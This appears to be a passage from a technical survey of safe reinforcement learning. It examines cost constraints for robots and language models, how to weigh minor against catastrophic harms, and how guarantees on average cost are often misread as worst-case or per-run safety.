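The algorithm starts with the step that PPO, a standard reward-maximizing method, would take. It keeps this step if the estimated cost and its estimated rate of change satisfy a safety condition. Otherwise, it searches for the closest step that does. If the first policy is safe and each update has an error probability of at most β′, then, with probability at least 1 − Kβ′, no policy over K updates exceeds the limit by more than a fixed margin. An engineer who wants no violation can tighten the limit by that margin.

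As in Thomas's correction, the error probability adds up over rounds. Going by the reported settings, the humanoid's walking policy went through about 7,900 updates, so with β′ = 0.01% the guarantee would hold with a probability of only 21%. Keeping the total error probability at 5% requires a β′ of about 0.0006%.

The number of runs required is much more demanding. To estimate the cost's rate of change to within ε, the theorem calls for at least

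2nB² ln(4n/β′) / ε²

runs per update, where n is the number of policy parameters and B is the largest possible size of any component of the estimate. The walking network has more than 40,000 parameters. Suppose B = 1 and ε = 0.002. The theorem then requires about 490 billion runs before each update. Even with unbiased estimates, the humanoid settings would still allow a violation of at least 0.1. The experiment used 2,048 simulated robots for 32 steps each, or 0.64 seconds of walking.

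Mestres and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of runs or the step size. They also have no tight estimate of the bias that standard training techniques introduce. In one task they tightened the constraint during training, which the theorem does not directly cover. They describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed.

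The target in the humanoid experiments was also a failure probability of at most 10% over a 500-step run. But at their discount factor of 0.99, the cost conversion described earlier gives no useful limit for runs that long.

The evidence for safety is therefore mainly experimental. The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl in simulation, with five training runs per method. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 meters high, limit its tilt and keep its center of pressure within its footprint. It violated these limits much less often than one trained with PPO alone and eventually earned similar rewards. In the squatting task, the method was safer than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks.

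The researchers also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved toward it. The drone's violation rate stayed low throughout training in simulation. They then transferred the humanoid and drone policies to real robots without further training. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the paper gives no failure rate for the hardware tests.

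The drone's target was a failure probability of at most 5% in a ten-second run. If the finished policy completed just 59 independent test flights without a failure, the result would support that limit at 95% confidence under the test conditions.

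## Minor and catastrophic harms in one cost signal

Every guarantee so far takes the cost signal as given, but a robot can do several kinds of harm, and engineers often add them together. Suppose a warehouse vehicle incurs a cost of 1 for each scrape against a shelf and 10,000 for each fatal collision with a worker. Its episode cost is

C = number of scrapes + 10,000 × number of fatal collisions,

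and its expected cost must stay at or below 25. The weights set an exchange rate of 10,000 scrapes per death, and the budget lets the vehicle pay for extra deaths with fewer scrapes.

### What the weights permit

Suppose the vehicle can drive slowly through narrow aisles, where it often touches the shelves, or fast along a wide main aisle full of workers.

| | Narrow aisles | Main aisle |
|---|---|---|
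| Scrapes per run | 24 | 5 |
| Fatal collisions per 10,000 runs | 1 | 20 |
| Mean cost of scrapes | 24 | 5 |
| Mean cost of collisions | 1 | 20 |
| Total mean cost | 25 | 25 |

Both routes meet the budget exactly, so the agent will take the main aisle if it is faster. Over 10,000 runs, taking the main aisle causes 190,000 fewer scrapes and 19 more deaths.

A larger weight on fatal collisions makes this trade much harder. If a fatal collision costs 1,000,000, the mean cost is 124 in the narrow aisles and 2,005 in the main aisle. With a budget of 124, even a route with no scrapes could have a fatal collision in at most 0.0124% of runs, compared with 0.01% in the narrow aisles.

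However, learning then depends on events that the agent rarely sees. As with policy 3, most small batches of runs contain no disaster, and estimating the narrow aisles' mean cost of 124 with a standard error of 10% takes about 650,000 runs. The larger weight increases the effect of errors in the agent's estimate of how often collisions happen, without adding any information to improve that estimate.

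*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) argues that this problem is unavoidable when safety depends on an expected reward. Suppose accidents happen with probability p and careless driving can gain at most 1 unit of reward. The accident penalty must be at least 1/p to outweigh that gain in expectation. The variance of the reward is then roughly p × (1/p)² = 1/p. If p is one in a million, the standard deviation is about 1,000, far larger than the reward differences in ordinary driving. The paper concludes that any algorithm that relies on expected reward for safety needs at least about 1/p sampled runs.

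### Exchange rates in published driving rewards

A collision penalty also sets how much other reward can offset a collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent with a penalty of 100 may still choose a collision if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Suppose a car receives 1 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward if the car completes 100 trips per crash, or drives about 1,000 km between crashes. To make driving worthwhile only above a million kilometers per crash, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

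*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this test to nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher total reward to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. Even the strictest rewarded driving more than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards do not apply to it.

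Researchers have a practical reason to choose small penalties for crashes. An untrained agent crashes so often that a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty to its proper value during training.

### The case for one signal

Using the same exchange rate between scrapes and deaths at every site prevents needless harm. Suppose one warehouse accepts 50,000 extra scrapes to prevent one death, while another refuses to accept 2,000 to do the same. If the first allowed one more death and the second prevented one, total deaths would stay the same and there would be 48,000 fewer scrapes. A similar gain is possible between any two sites that have different rates and can make such changes.

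Expected-utility theory gives a more general argument. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern for preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
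- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A designer's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of a single number. Continuity, the most controversial axiom, implies that a small enough chance of a fatal collision is no worse than a guaranteed scrape. If a scrape has a weight of 1 and a fatal collision a weight of 10,000, the threshold is one in 10,000.

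Expected-cost limits violate independence as well as continuity. Independence implies that mixing a worse option into a better one never improves it. The one-choice robot from an earlier section is not allowed to take the risky action every time, so its designer ranks that policy below always playing safe. Yet the designer ranks a mixture that takes the risky action 10% of the time above always playing safe.

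The theorem does not justify every weighted sum, though, because the number it assigns to each complete outcome need not rise by the same amount with every scrape. To obtain rewards that build up step by step, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events do not affect preferences about the future.

A single cost signal also allows simple algorithms. On one task in *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tasks for agents that see through a camera, a standard algorithm with a cost penalty had almost no cost and earned the highest reward of any method within the safety limit. But the results varied widely across penalty weights between 0.1 and 2, and finding a good weight took slow trial and error.

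Physical estimates of harm can make the weights less arbitrary. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) multiplies the probability of a collision by an estimate of harm based on the effective collision speed. A fast impact therefore counts for more than a slow one, whereas a chance constraint may count both equally. The method also calculates the risks to the car and to the other road user separately, so designers still have to decide how to compare them.

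### The case against

The most common objection to using one cost signal is that some harms are irreversible. A company can repaint a scraped shelf, but avoiding scrapes does nothing for the family of a dead worker. A defender of one signal can answer that permanent harm should get a larger weight. The remaining disagreement is about continuity, meaning whether some finite number of scrapes is as bad as a death.

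A total can also hide severe harm, much as a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained driving agents without any penalty for hitting vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, and counted these collisions separately from collisions with vehicles. A reward based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles (0.170, compared with 0.230 for the paper's own method), but the paper's method had the lowest rate with vulnerable road users (0.273). Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than another car.

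People may disagree about that rate. In the warehouse, a manager who puts the cost of a death at 5,000 would prefer the main aisle, where the mean cost is 15, to the narrow aisles, where it is 24.5. For a worker who puts the cost of a death at 20,000, the means are 45 and 26, so the worker would prefer the narrow aisles. If the engineers publish only the total, neither person can work out which route is better by their own figure.

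### Separate budgets and bans

Engineers can instead set separate limits, such as

E[number of scrapes] ≤ 25 and P(fatal collision) ≤ 0.01%.

The narrow aisles meet both limits. The main aisle fails the second and would still fail it with no scrapes. With two limits, the Lagrangian method needs a separate multiplier for each.

The multipliers still imply an exchange rate. If preventing one more scrape lowers the optimal reward by 0.01 units and preventing one more death lowers it by 500, the implied rate is 50,000 scrapes per death. This rate depends on the building and the task, so separate limits can produce the same inconsistency between warehouses as before. With separate limits, however, the people affected can agree on a maximum risk of death without agreeing on how many scrapes equal one death.

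*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives each harm its own cost function, budget and critic. The agent may take an action only if it passes the safety check for every harm. But checking each harm separately can miss a conflict. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor that ends in a fork, where the left branch leads to a collision and the right branch drains the battery. Entering the corridor passes the collision check because the robot can turn right, and it passes the battery check because the robot can turn left. At the fork, no action passes both checks.

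The constraints can take different forms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of drones in a communication network, where collision avoidance must hold in every state but a delay limit can apply statistically over a period. For the warehouse, engineers could require a zero probability of fatal collisions and set an average budget for scrapes. *SB-TRPO* (2025) supports requiring zero cost where any cost means catastrophe, because a positive average budget allows some catastrophes. If the disturbances make a zero probability impossible, the engineers need a chance constraint instead.

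The 2016 driving paper puts hard constraints outside the learning algorithm. The learned policy produces "desires", which the system turns into a cost for each possible driving path. A separate planner then applies the hard constraints when choosing a path, so the agent does not have to learn them from accidents.

*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) reports collisions and collapses separately for a simulated four-legged robot that must avoid obstacles and stay upright. With a tuned weighted sum of reward and risk, the robot averaged 69.7 collisions and 0.39 collapses. With Recovery RL, which has a separate policy for escaping danger, it averaged 6.5 collisions and 0.42 collapses, and its reward was slightly higher. The two methods also differ in ways other than how they combine harms, so the comparison does not isolate the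 effect of the weighted sum.

### Ranking the harms

Separate limits can conflict. For example, to avoid a pedestrian, a car may have to brake harder than its comfort limit allows. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) tested this case with a policy that learned from an expert controller.

| Constraints | Collision rate |
|---|---|
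| Expert controller | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Acceleration and pedestrian safety, ranked equally | 14% |
| Pedestrian safety ranked above acceleration | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the car could not brake hard enough. Ranking pedestrian safety first let the car exceed the limit, but only as far as necessary.

A lexicographic ordering applies such a ranking without exception. The designer compares policies on the most important harm and considers the next one only if they tie, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying every axiom except continuity can be represented by comparing lists of numbers in this way.

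Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for safe outcomes but otherwise replace it with a "Safety First" axiom, under which any gamble with a positive probability of catastrophe is worse than every safe gamble. They prove that two numbers are enough to rank gambles: the probability of safety and, for breaking ties, the expected utility when nothing catastrophic happens. If the problem is finite and future rewards are discounted, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, which an expected-cost limit does not guarantee.

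With a lexicographic objective, the warehouse agent would choose a route with a 0.01% risk of death over one with a 0.0101% risk, even if the second were a hundred times faster. Speed would matter only when the risks were exactly equal, which is rare. If the agent estimates the risks from data, sampling errors could determine which of two almost equally safe routes it chooses. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only harms that designers cannot trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

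Some papers use the word "lexicographic" more loosely. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking for driving that puts avoiding collisions first, then traffic rules, then fuel efficiency or comfort. Its single-cost algorithm learns from recorded data in two phases. It first reduces expected cost, then increases reward with a multiplier that penalizes costs above a budget. In the second phase, the agent may accept more cost for more reward as long as it stays within the budget, so the final requirement is an ordinary expected-cost limit.

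Starting with a very safe policy can also affect what the agent learns. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* first trains such a policy and then relaxes it to the required probability of safety. In one test, the agent kept to a cautious route and never learned to take a lower-cost path through a narrow gap. The paper suggests the order of training may be responsible.

### When a tiny risk decides everything

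Almost any movement by a warehouse vehicle has some chance of killing someone. If staying parked has no such risk, giving strict priority to avoiding deaths requires the vehicle to stay parked forever, however useful its work would be.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects to moral theories that give some reasons absolute priority. Such a theory forbids nearly everything if it rules out any chance of the prohibited harm, and almost never applies if the harm must be certain. The obvious compromise is a probability threshold below which the benefits may justify the risk.

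Huemer argues that a risk threshold leads to a paradox. Suppose the limit is 0.01% and each of two trips has an independent risk of 0.008%. The threshold would permit each trip, whether or not the vehicle makes the other, but forbid the pair, because their combined risk is about 0.016%. The verdict also depends on whether someone describes the trips as two actions or one.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the problem affects any absolute rule that judges an action only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. No such rule can do all four of the following: always give a verdict, permit some risks, forbid some harms that are less than certain, and treat morally equivalent actions alike. Rules that compare an action with the available alternatives can avoid the problem. For example, a rule could forbid any action that risks more wrong than an available alternative.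 This rule still permits the least bad option when every option is risky, but it would require a vehicle that can park without risk to stay parked.

Engineers can avoid the paradox by setting the threshold for a whole period, such as a 0.01% risk of death per year, and dividing that risk among trips, as in risk allocation. Whether one trip is acceptable then depends on the others. The engineers still have to choose the period and decide whether the limit covers one vehicle or the whole fleet. Within the limit, reducing risk has no priority over increasing reward.

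### Severity classes in aviation

Aviation regulators set a different probability limit for each level of severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies these levels to failures of aircraft systems.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
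| Major | Physical distress, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The maximum acceptable probability of a failure falls by a factor of 100 from each severity class to the next more severe one. A low rate of minor failures does not permit a higher rate of catastrophic ones. The numbers are guidelines, and manufacturers do not have to calculate the probability of minor failures.

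The limits apply to each failure condition separately, such as the loss of a particular function. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the 10⁻⁹ limit from a target of at most one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. It assumes that 100 conditions could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed one per billion hours. If an airplane type flies 50 million hours in total, a condition at its limit has about a 5% chance of occurring. If all 100 conditions are at their limits, the expected number of accidents over those hours is five.

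The limits can also help engineers choose weights if they must use one cost signal. Suppose the limit for minor failures is 1,000,000 times the limit for catastrophic ones. If a minor failure has a weight of 1 and a catastrophic one 10,000, a budget just large enough for one condition of each class at its limit would also allow a system with no minor failures to have catastrophic ones at 101 times their limit. Raising the catastrophic weight to 1,000,000, the ratio of the two limits, and recalculating the budget would reduce this to twice the limit. Halving the new budget would guarantee both limits, but it would also rule out systems that are at both limits at once.

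Manufacturers cannot confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour through flight tests, because 95% confidence would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, by the earlier formula for failure-free tests. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If two independent parts each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Because such calculations are uncertain, the FAA generally considers them insufficient by themselves for catastrophic failures. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and that manufacturers consider causes that could disable several parts at once.

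### Charging for near misses

In the 2026 robot navigation paper, near misses add to the cost and a collision ends the run. The simulated robot crosses a 10-meter-square arena with eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 meters of an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 meters counts as a collision. The paper's method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst tenth of runs to 10.

| Method | Mean cost | Collision rate | Runs that reached the goal |
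|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO (expected cost) | 1.17 | 4.0% | 90.0% |
| VIA (CVaR) | 1.52 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| WCSAC (CVaR) | 1.79 | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| CVaR-CPO (CVaR) | 3.22 | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian (expected cost) | 3.52 | 36.0% | 64.0% |

RCPO had the lowest cost but more collisions than VIA. The difference in collisions is weak evidence because each method had only five training runs and ten test routes. If each trained policy ran each route once, RCPO's 4% collision rate represents two collisions in 50 test runs.

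A policy can have a low cost and still collide often because of how the cost signal is defined. A collision costs 1, the same as a step spent too close to an obstacle, and it ends the run, which prevents further costs. A robot that drives straight into an obstacle may incur a total cost of only 2 or 3, while one that follows a wall at 0.45 meters for 12 steps incurs a cost of 12 without touching anything. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was far below 10 even though it collided in more than a third of its runs. Engineers could fix this by adding a cost for every remaining step of the run when the robot collides, or by setting a separate limit on collisions.

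The size of the tail also affected VIA's collision rate. The rate rose to 10% when VIA limited the average cost of the worst half of runs instead of the worst tenth, and to 12% when it used the worst 90%.

The researchers then ran 500 trials with a real robot, and VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%. They also checked individual states by simulating several actions the policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. In the real trials, 99.2% of states passed this check, almost the same share as in simulation. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* interprets this as evidence that the robot kept its safety margins, even though collisions became almost five times as common.

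## How average guarantees are mistaken for worst-case ones

Readers can expect too much from a theorem about an average, even when the theorem is correct. In safe reinforcement learning, they can easily make four mistakes of this kind.

| What the guarantee covers | What a reader may think it covers |
|---|---|
| The mean cost over many runs | The cost of every run |
| The policy at the end of training | Every policy the agent tries during training |
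| The exact solution of an optimization problem | The neural network that training produces |
| The average over starting states or prompts | Each starting state or prompt |

### Titles that promise zero violation

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, motivate their work with power systems and self-driving vehicles, where they say violations could be catastrophic. Their algorithm, CSPDA, gives each step a score between −1 and 1, where higher is safer, and requires the expected score to be at least zero, which is what "zero violation" means here. This is an improvement on most earlier methods, which allowed a small shortfall.

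However, this guarantee does not apply to individual runs. Suppose a policy scores 1 at every step in half of its runs and −1 at every step in the other half. Its expected score is zero, so it has zero violation, even though half of its runs get the lowest possible safety score. CSPDA trains with a slightly stricter limit to leave room for errors. If that limit were 0.1 instead of 0, 45% of runs could still be unsafe. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (2022) tightens a limit on an expected value in the same way.

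In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) promise "no constraint violation in every episode". They define the violation in an episode as the expected cost of that episode's policy minus the budget. The guarantee therefore limits the average cost of each policy, but because an episode is one run, it sounds like a limit on the cost of each run. A policy whose cost is ten times the budget in a tenth of runs and zero in the rest has no violation in any episode under this definition.

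Yu and colleagues add up the positive violations and call the total "hard constraint violation", which is the strong regret described earlier. They reject weaker measures for applications such as collision avoidance, where a single violation can cause substantial problems. However, their own guarantee also allows individual runs to exceed the budget.

Researchers use "worst case" just as loosely. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* optimizes CVaR, which is the average of a tail. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) describes research on limits like CVaR as an attempt to focus on the worst case. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* introduces its CVaR experiments in similar terms. McCarthy and colleagues more precisely describe WCSAC as a method that limits CVaR.

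The phrase "worst case" can also lose its original meaning when a later paper repeats it. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of constraints that must hold at every step, credits one algorithm with inheriting CPO's guarantee on "worst case cost violation". CPO bounds the mean cost of a new policy, but readers of such a survey could easily think the bound covers the worst run.

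Even a limit at every step can be a limit on an average. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls such limits indispensable for avoiding accidents, but writes them as

E[cₜ | sₜ] ≤ ε at every step t.

A limit ε on the expected cost at each step averages over the policy's random choice of action. If hitting a person costs 100 and ε = 1, the robot may choose an action that hits someone with probability 1% at every step. The limit bans costly actions outright only when ε is zero and no cost is negative. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a stricter kind of rule, under which a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface.

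### Safety before training ends

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* notes that most theoretical results concern the final policy, and that keeping earlier policies safe is much harder. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that its algorithm ensures safety only on convergence, not during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) warns that standard CMDP algorithms do not necessarily ensure safety during training.

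The mistake is easier to make when an algorithm's output is an average over training. CSPDA computes a set of visit frequencies in each iteration and returns their average. If it alternated between solutions with expected scores of 0.5 and −0.3, the average would have an expected score of 0.1 and meet the limit, although half of the solutions did not. These unsafe solutions harm no one because CSPDA learns from a simulator, but they could cause harm on a real robot.

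The guarantee for DOPE+, an algorithm by Yu and colleagues, covers every policy used in training, but it limits only expected cost. The algorithm estimates the cost of each action from past episodes, then adds one margin for uncertainty about costs and another for uncertainty about transitions. It accepts a policy only if the estimated total, including both margins, is within the budget. The guarantee holds with high probability and requires a known policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget.

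The theorem's margins are very large. For a problem with only ten states and ten steps, the transition margin includes a term of more than 100 million divided by the number of past visits. No policy can pass until the agent has tried some action about 100 million times in the same state and at the same step. Smaller margins would let the agent learn sooner, but the theorem would no longer apply.

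### Theorems about exact solutions

A theorem may also describe the best possible solution of a problem that training solves only roughly. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train language models to maximize

E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d),

where R is a score for helpfulness and C a score for harm. The penalty applies only if the average cost exceeds d. Their theorem states that if a model maximizes this objective exactly, and no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, then

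E[C] ≤ d + ε whenever λ ≥ R_max / ε.

With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. (If rewards can be negative, two policies can differ by 2R_max, so λ would have to be twice as large.) In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a fixed, moderate λ rather than calculating it from R_max. They also add a term, missing from the theorem's objective, that keeps the model close to its starting point. Training is also not guaranteed to find the exact maximum for a model with billions of parameters.

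The result therefore does not certify the trained model. Human evaluators preferred its answers in about 60% of comparisons, which is useful evidence but does not measure E[C].

The theorem would not cover individual answers even if training were perfect. Pandit and colleagues criticize Lagrangian methods for satisfying constraints only on average across training iterations, and argue that guarantees for each case are essential against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then acknowledge that their own objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)".

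A similar gap appears when a method uses a neural network to check whether an action is safe. Conservative Safety Critics, for example, keeps sampling actions until the network accepts one. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that covers this method, points out that errors in the network weaken the safety guarantee.

### Averages over starting states

Bai and colleagues average the expected cost over a distribution of starting states, as do Yu and colleagues. A policy can meet such a limit and still be far over budget from some starting states, as with the room layouts in the first section. Yu and colleagues mention healthcare, where the right restrictions depend on the patient's condition. If a treatment policy met the budget on average but not for one group of patients, no episode would count as a violation under Yu and colleagues' theorem, even if the patient treated was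 from that group.

With language models, each prompt is a starting state. A limit on average harm can therefore let a model answer some prompts harmfully every time, as long as its answers to the others score well.

### How common the misreadings are

No published audit appears to measure how often authors or readers make these mistakes. The closest evidence is a table in the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues. It lists algorithms for each type of constraint and marks whether they guarantee safety during training, after convergence, both or neither. The table has 17 entries for methods that limit expected cumulative cost and learn by acting in an environment.

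| Safety guarantee | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | CPO, the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO |
| After convergence only | 5 | CSPDA, CRPO |
| During training and after convergence | 1 | DOPE, the predecessor of DOPE+ |

Eight of the 11 entries without a guarantee are in general-purpose software libraries, compared with two of the six that have a guarantee. An engineer who picks an expected-cost method from a library will therefore probably get one without a guarantee. The survey also lists five methods that learn from recorded data, all of which count as safe during training because the agent does not act while it learns.

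These figures count theorems, not how often people misread guarantees. A paper can accurately describe a method that has no guarantee, and readers can misunderstand a guarantee that has been proved. The survey also covers work chosen as representative rather than a random sample.

The survey's marks are easy to misread. DOPE and MASE both have guarantees during training and after convergence, but DOPE's guarantees cover the expected cost of each policy, while MASE's cover the cost of every step. CPO has no mark, although Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on expected cost after each exact update. The survey may have left it blank because the practical algorithm doesn't perform the exact update that the theorem assumes.

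### The tails of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured how far mean cost and tail cost can differ in trained policies. They tested five expected-cost algorithms, with a cost budget of 25, on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks in which a simple robot must reach a goal or press a button among hazards. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest costs to estimate CVaR at α = 0.1.

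| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
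| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In every row, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost at least 4.4 times the budget. But only CPO's result fits the description "safe on average, unsafe in the tail". Its mean cost was 19, and the worst tenth of episodes contributed 13.9 of that. The other episodes averaged about 6. CPO also made little progress on the task.

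Even the mean costs of the other eight results were at least 47, so an engineer who checked only the mean would have noticed the problem. These results illustrate the difference between an exact solution and a trained network more than the difference between a mean and a tail.

On another task, PointPush1, two methods also had a low mean cost and a high tail cost. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a tail of 76, while Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. They report a tail-to-mean ratio of 10.2 for OQ-SAC. When costs are nonnegative, the average of the worst tenth cannot be more than ten times the mean, so the excess must come from rounding. A ratio this close to 10 means that nearly all of the cost occurred in the worst tenth of episodes. Both methods earned almost no reward.

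### Attempts to reduce the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger types of constraint, in 29 training runs on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

- In 13 runs, a network predicted whether the robot could avoid future violations. In some versions, the agent pursued reward only where the network predicted that it could.
- In four runs, the agent's state included its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL, and a penalty replaced the reward once the budget ran out.
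- In 12 runs, the multiplier responded to the tail of the ten most recent episodes. With only ten episodes, the worst tenth is a single episode.
- In nine runs, a critic predicted 32 quantiles of future cost for each action, and the agent avoided actions with a high predicted tail.

None of these brought the tail cost within the budget. Stronger penalties pushed the reward toward zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with a multiplier near zero kept a high reward, and their mean costs were far over budget.

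Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go. Each configuration had only one training run, so these methods may have missed a safe and useful policy.

The results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated animal or walker incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC adapts ORAC to penalize the worst quarter of predicted costs when improving its policy. The table gives the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, again with a budget of 25.

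| Task | OQ-SAC | WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0 | 597 | 581 |
| Ant | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 180 | 97 | 18 |
| Walker2d | 10.7 | 34.3 | 6.8 | 54 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within the budget in every training run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian's averages on Ant and Hopper are also below 25, but at least one run on each task exceeded the budget. Averaging over training runs can therefore hide an unsafe policy, just as averaging over episodes can hide a high-cost episode.

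Limiting the mean cost was sometimes enough to keep the tail cost within its limit. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only expected cost, met the tail limit in every run on Ant and Walker2d. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized mean cost instead of tail cost did the same on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming also trained SAC-Lagrangian with a lower budget, once per setting. On HalfCheetah, a budget of 10 reduced the tail cost to zero, but the reward was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. The inequality between the mean and CVaR guarantees a tail cost of at most 25 only if the mean is 2.5 or less, so the budget of 10 worked because of how the costs were distributed.

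Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. With OQ-SAC, all test episodes on HalfCheetah stayed within the budget, and most earned a high reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-reward. The explanation is partly circular, because a policy that stays within the budget in every episode must also have a tail within the budget.

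Even when most episodes are safe, the worst ones can far exceed the budget. In a test with two hazards on PointGoal1, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, but the worst tenth had an average cost of 116. The six episodes over budget must have averaged at least 177. On these 100 episodes, the policy would still satisfy a chance constraint that allows 10% of runs to exceed the budget.

The evidence has several limits. Most results come from three training runs, the policies acted deterministically during testing, and each tail estimate uses only ten episodes per policy. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task, so it is hard to tell whether the type of task or the pattern of costs was responsible. The study also tested trained policies, so it cannot show how often researchers misinterpret a mean.

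### From every response to the average response

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, openly replaced a limit on every case with a limit on an average. As in HC-RLHF, described earlier, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. Harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as

C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model may give.

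They explain that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, and instead require

E[C] + b ≤ 0,

where b is a constant they choose. (The paper calls it d.) They intend b to control the probability of harmful responses, but it limits only the average. Suppose b = 5, so the average cost must be at most −5. A model whose responses cost −20 half the time and 10 the other half meets the limit exactly, although half of its responses are harmful. If no response could cost less than −20, the limit would still allow almost 75% of responses to be slightly harmful.

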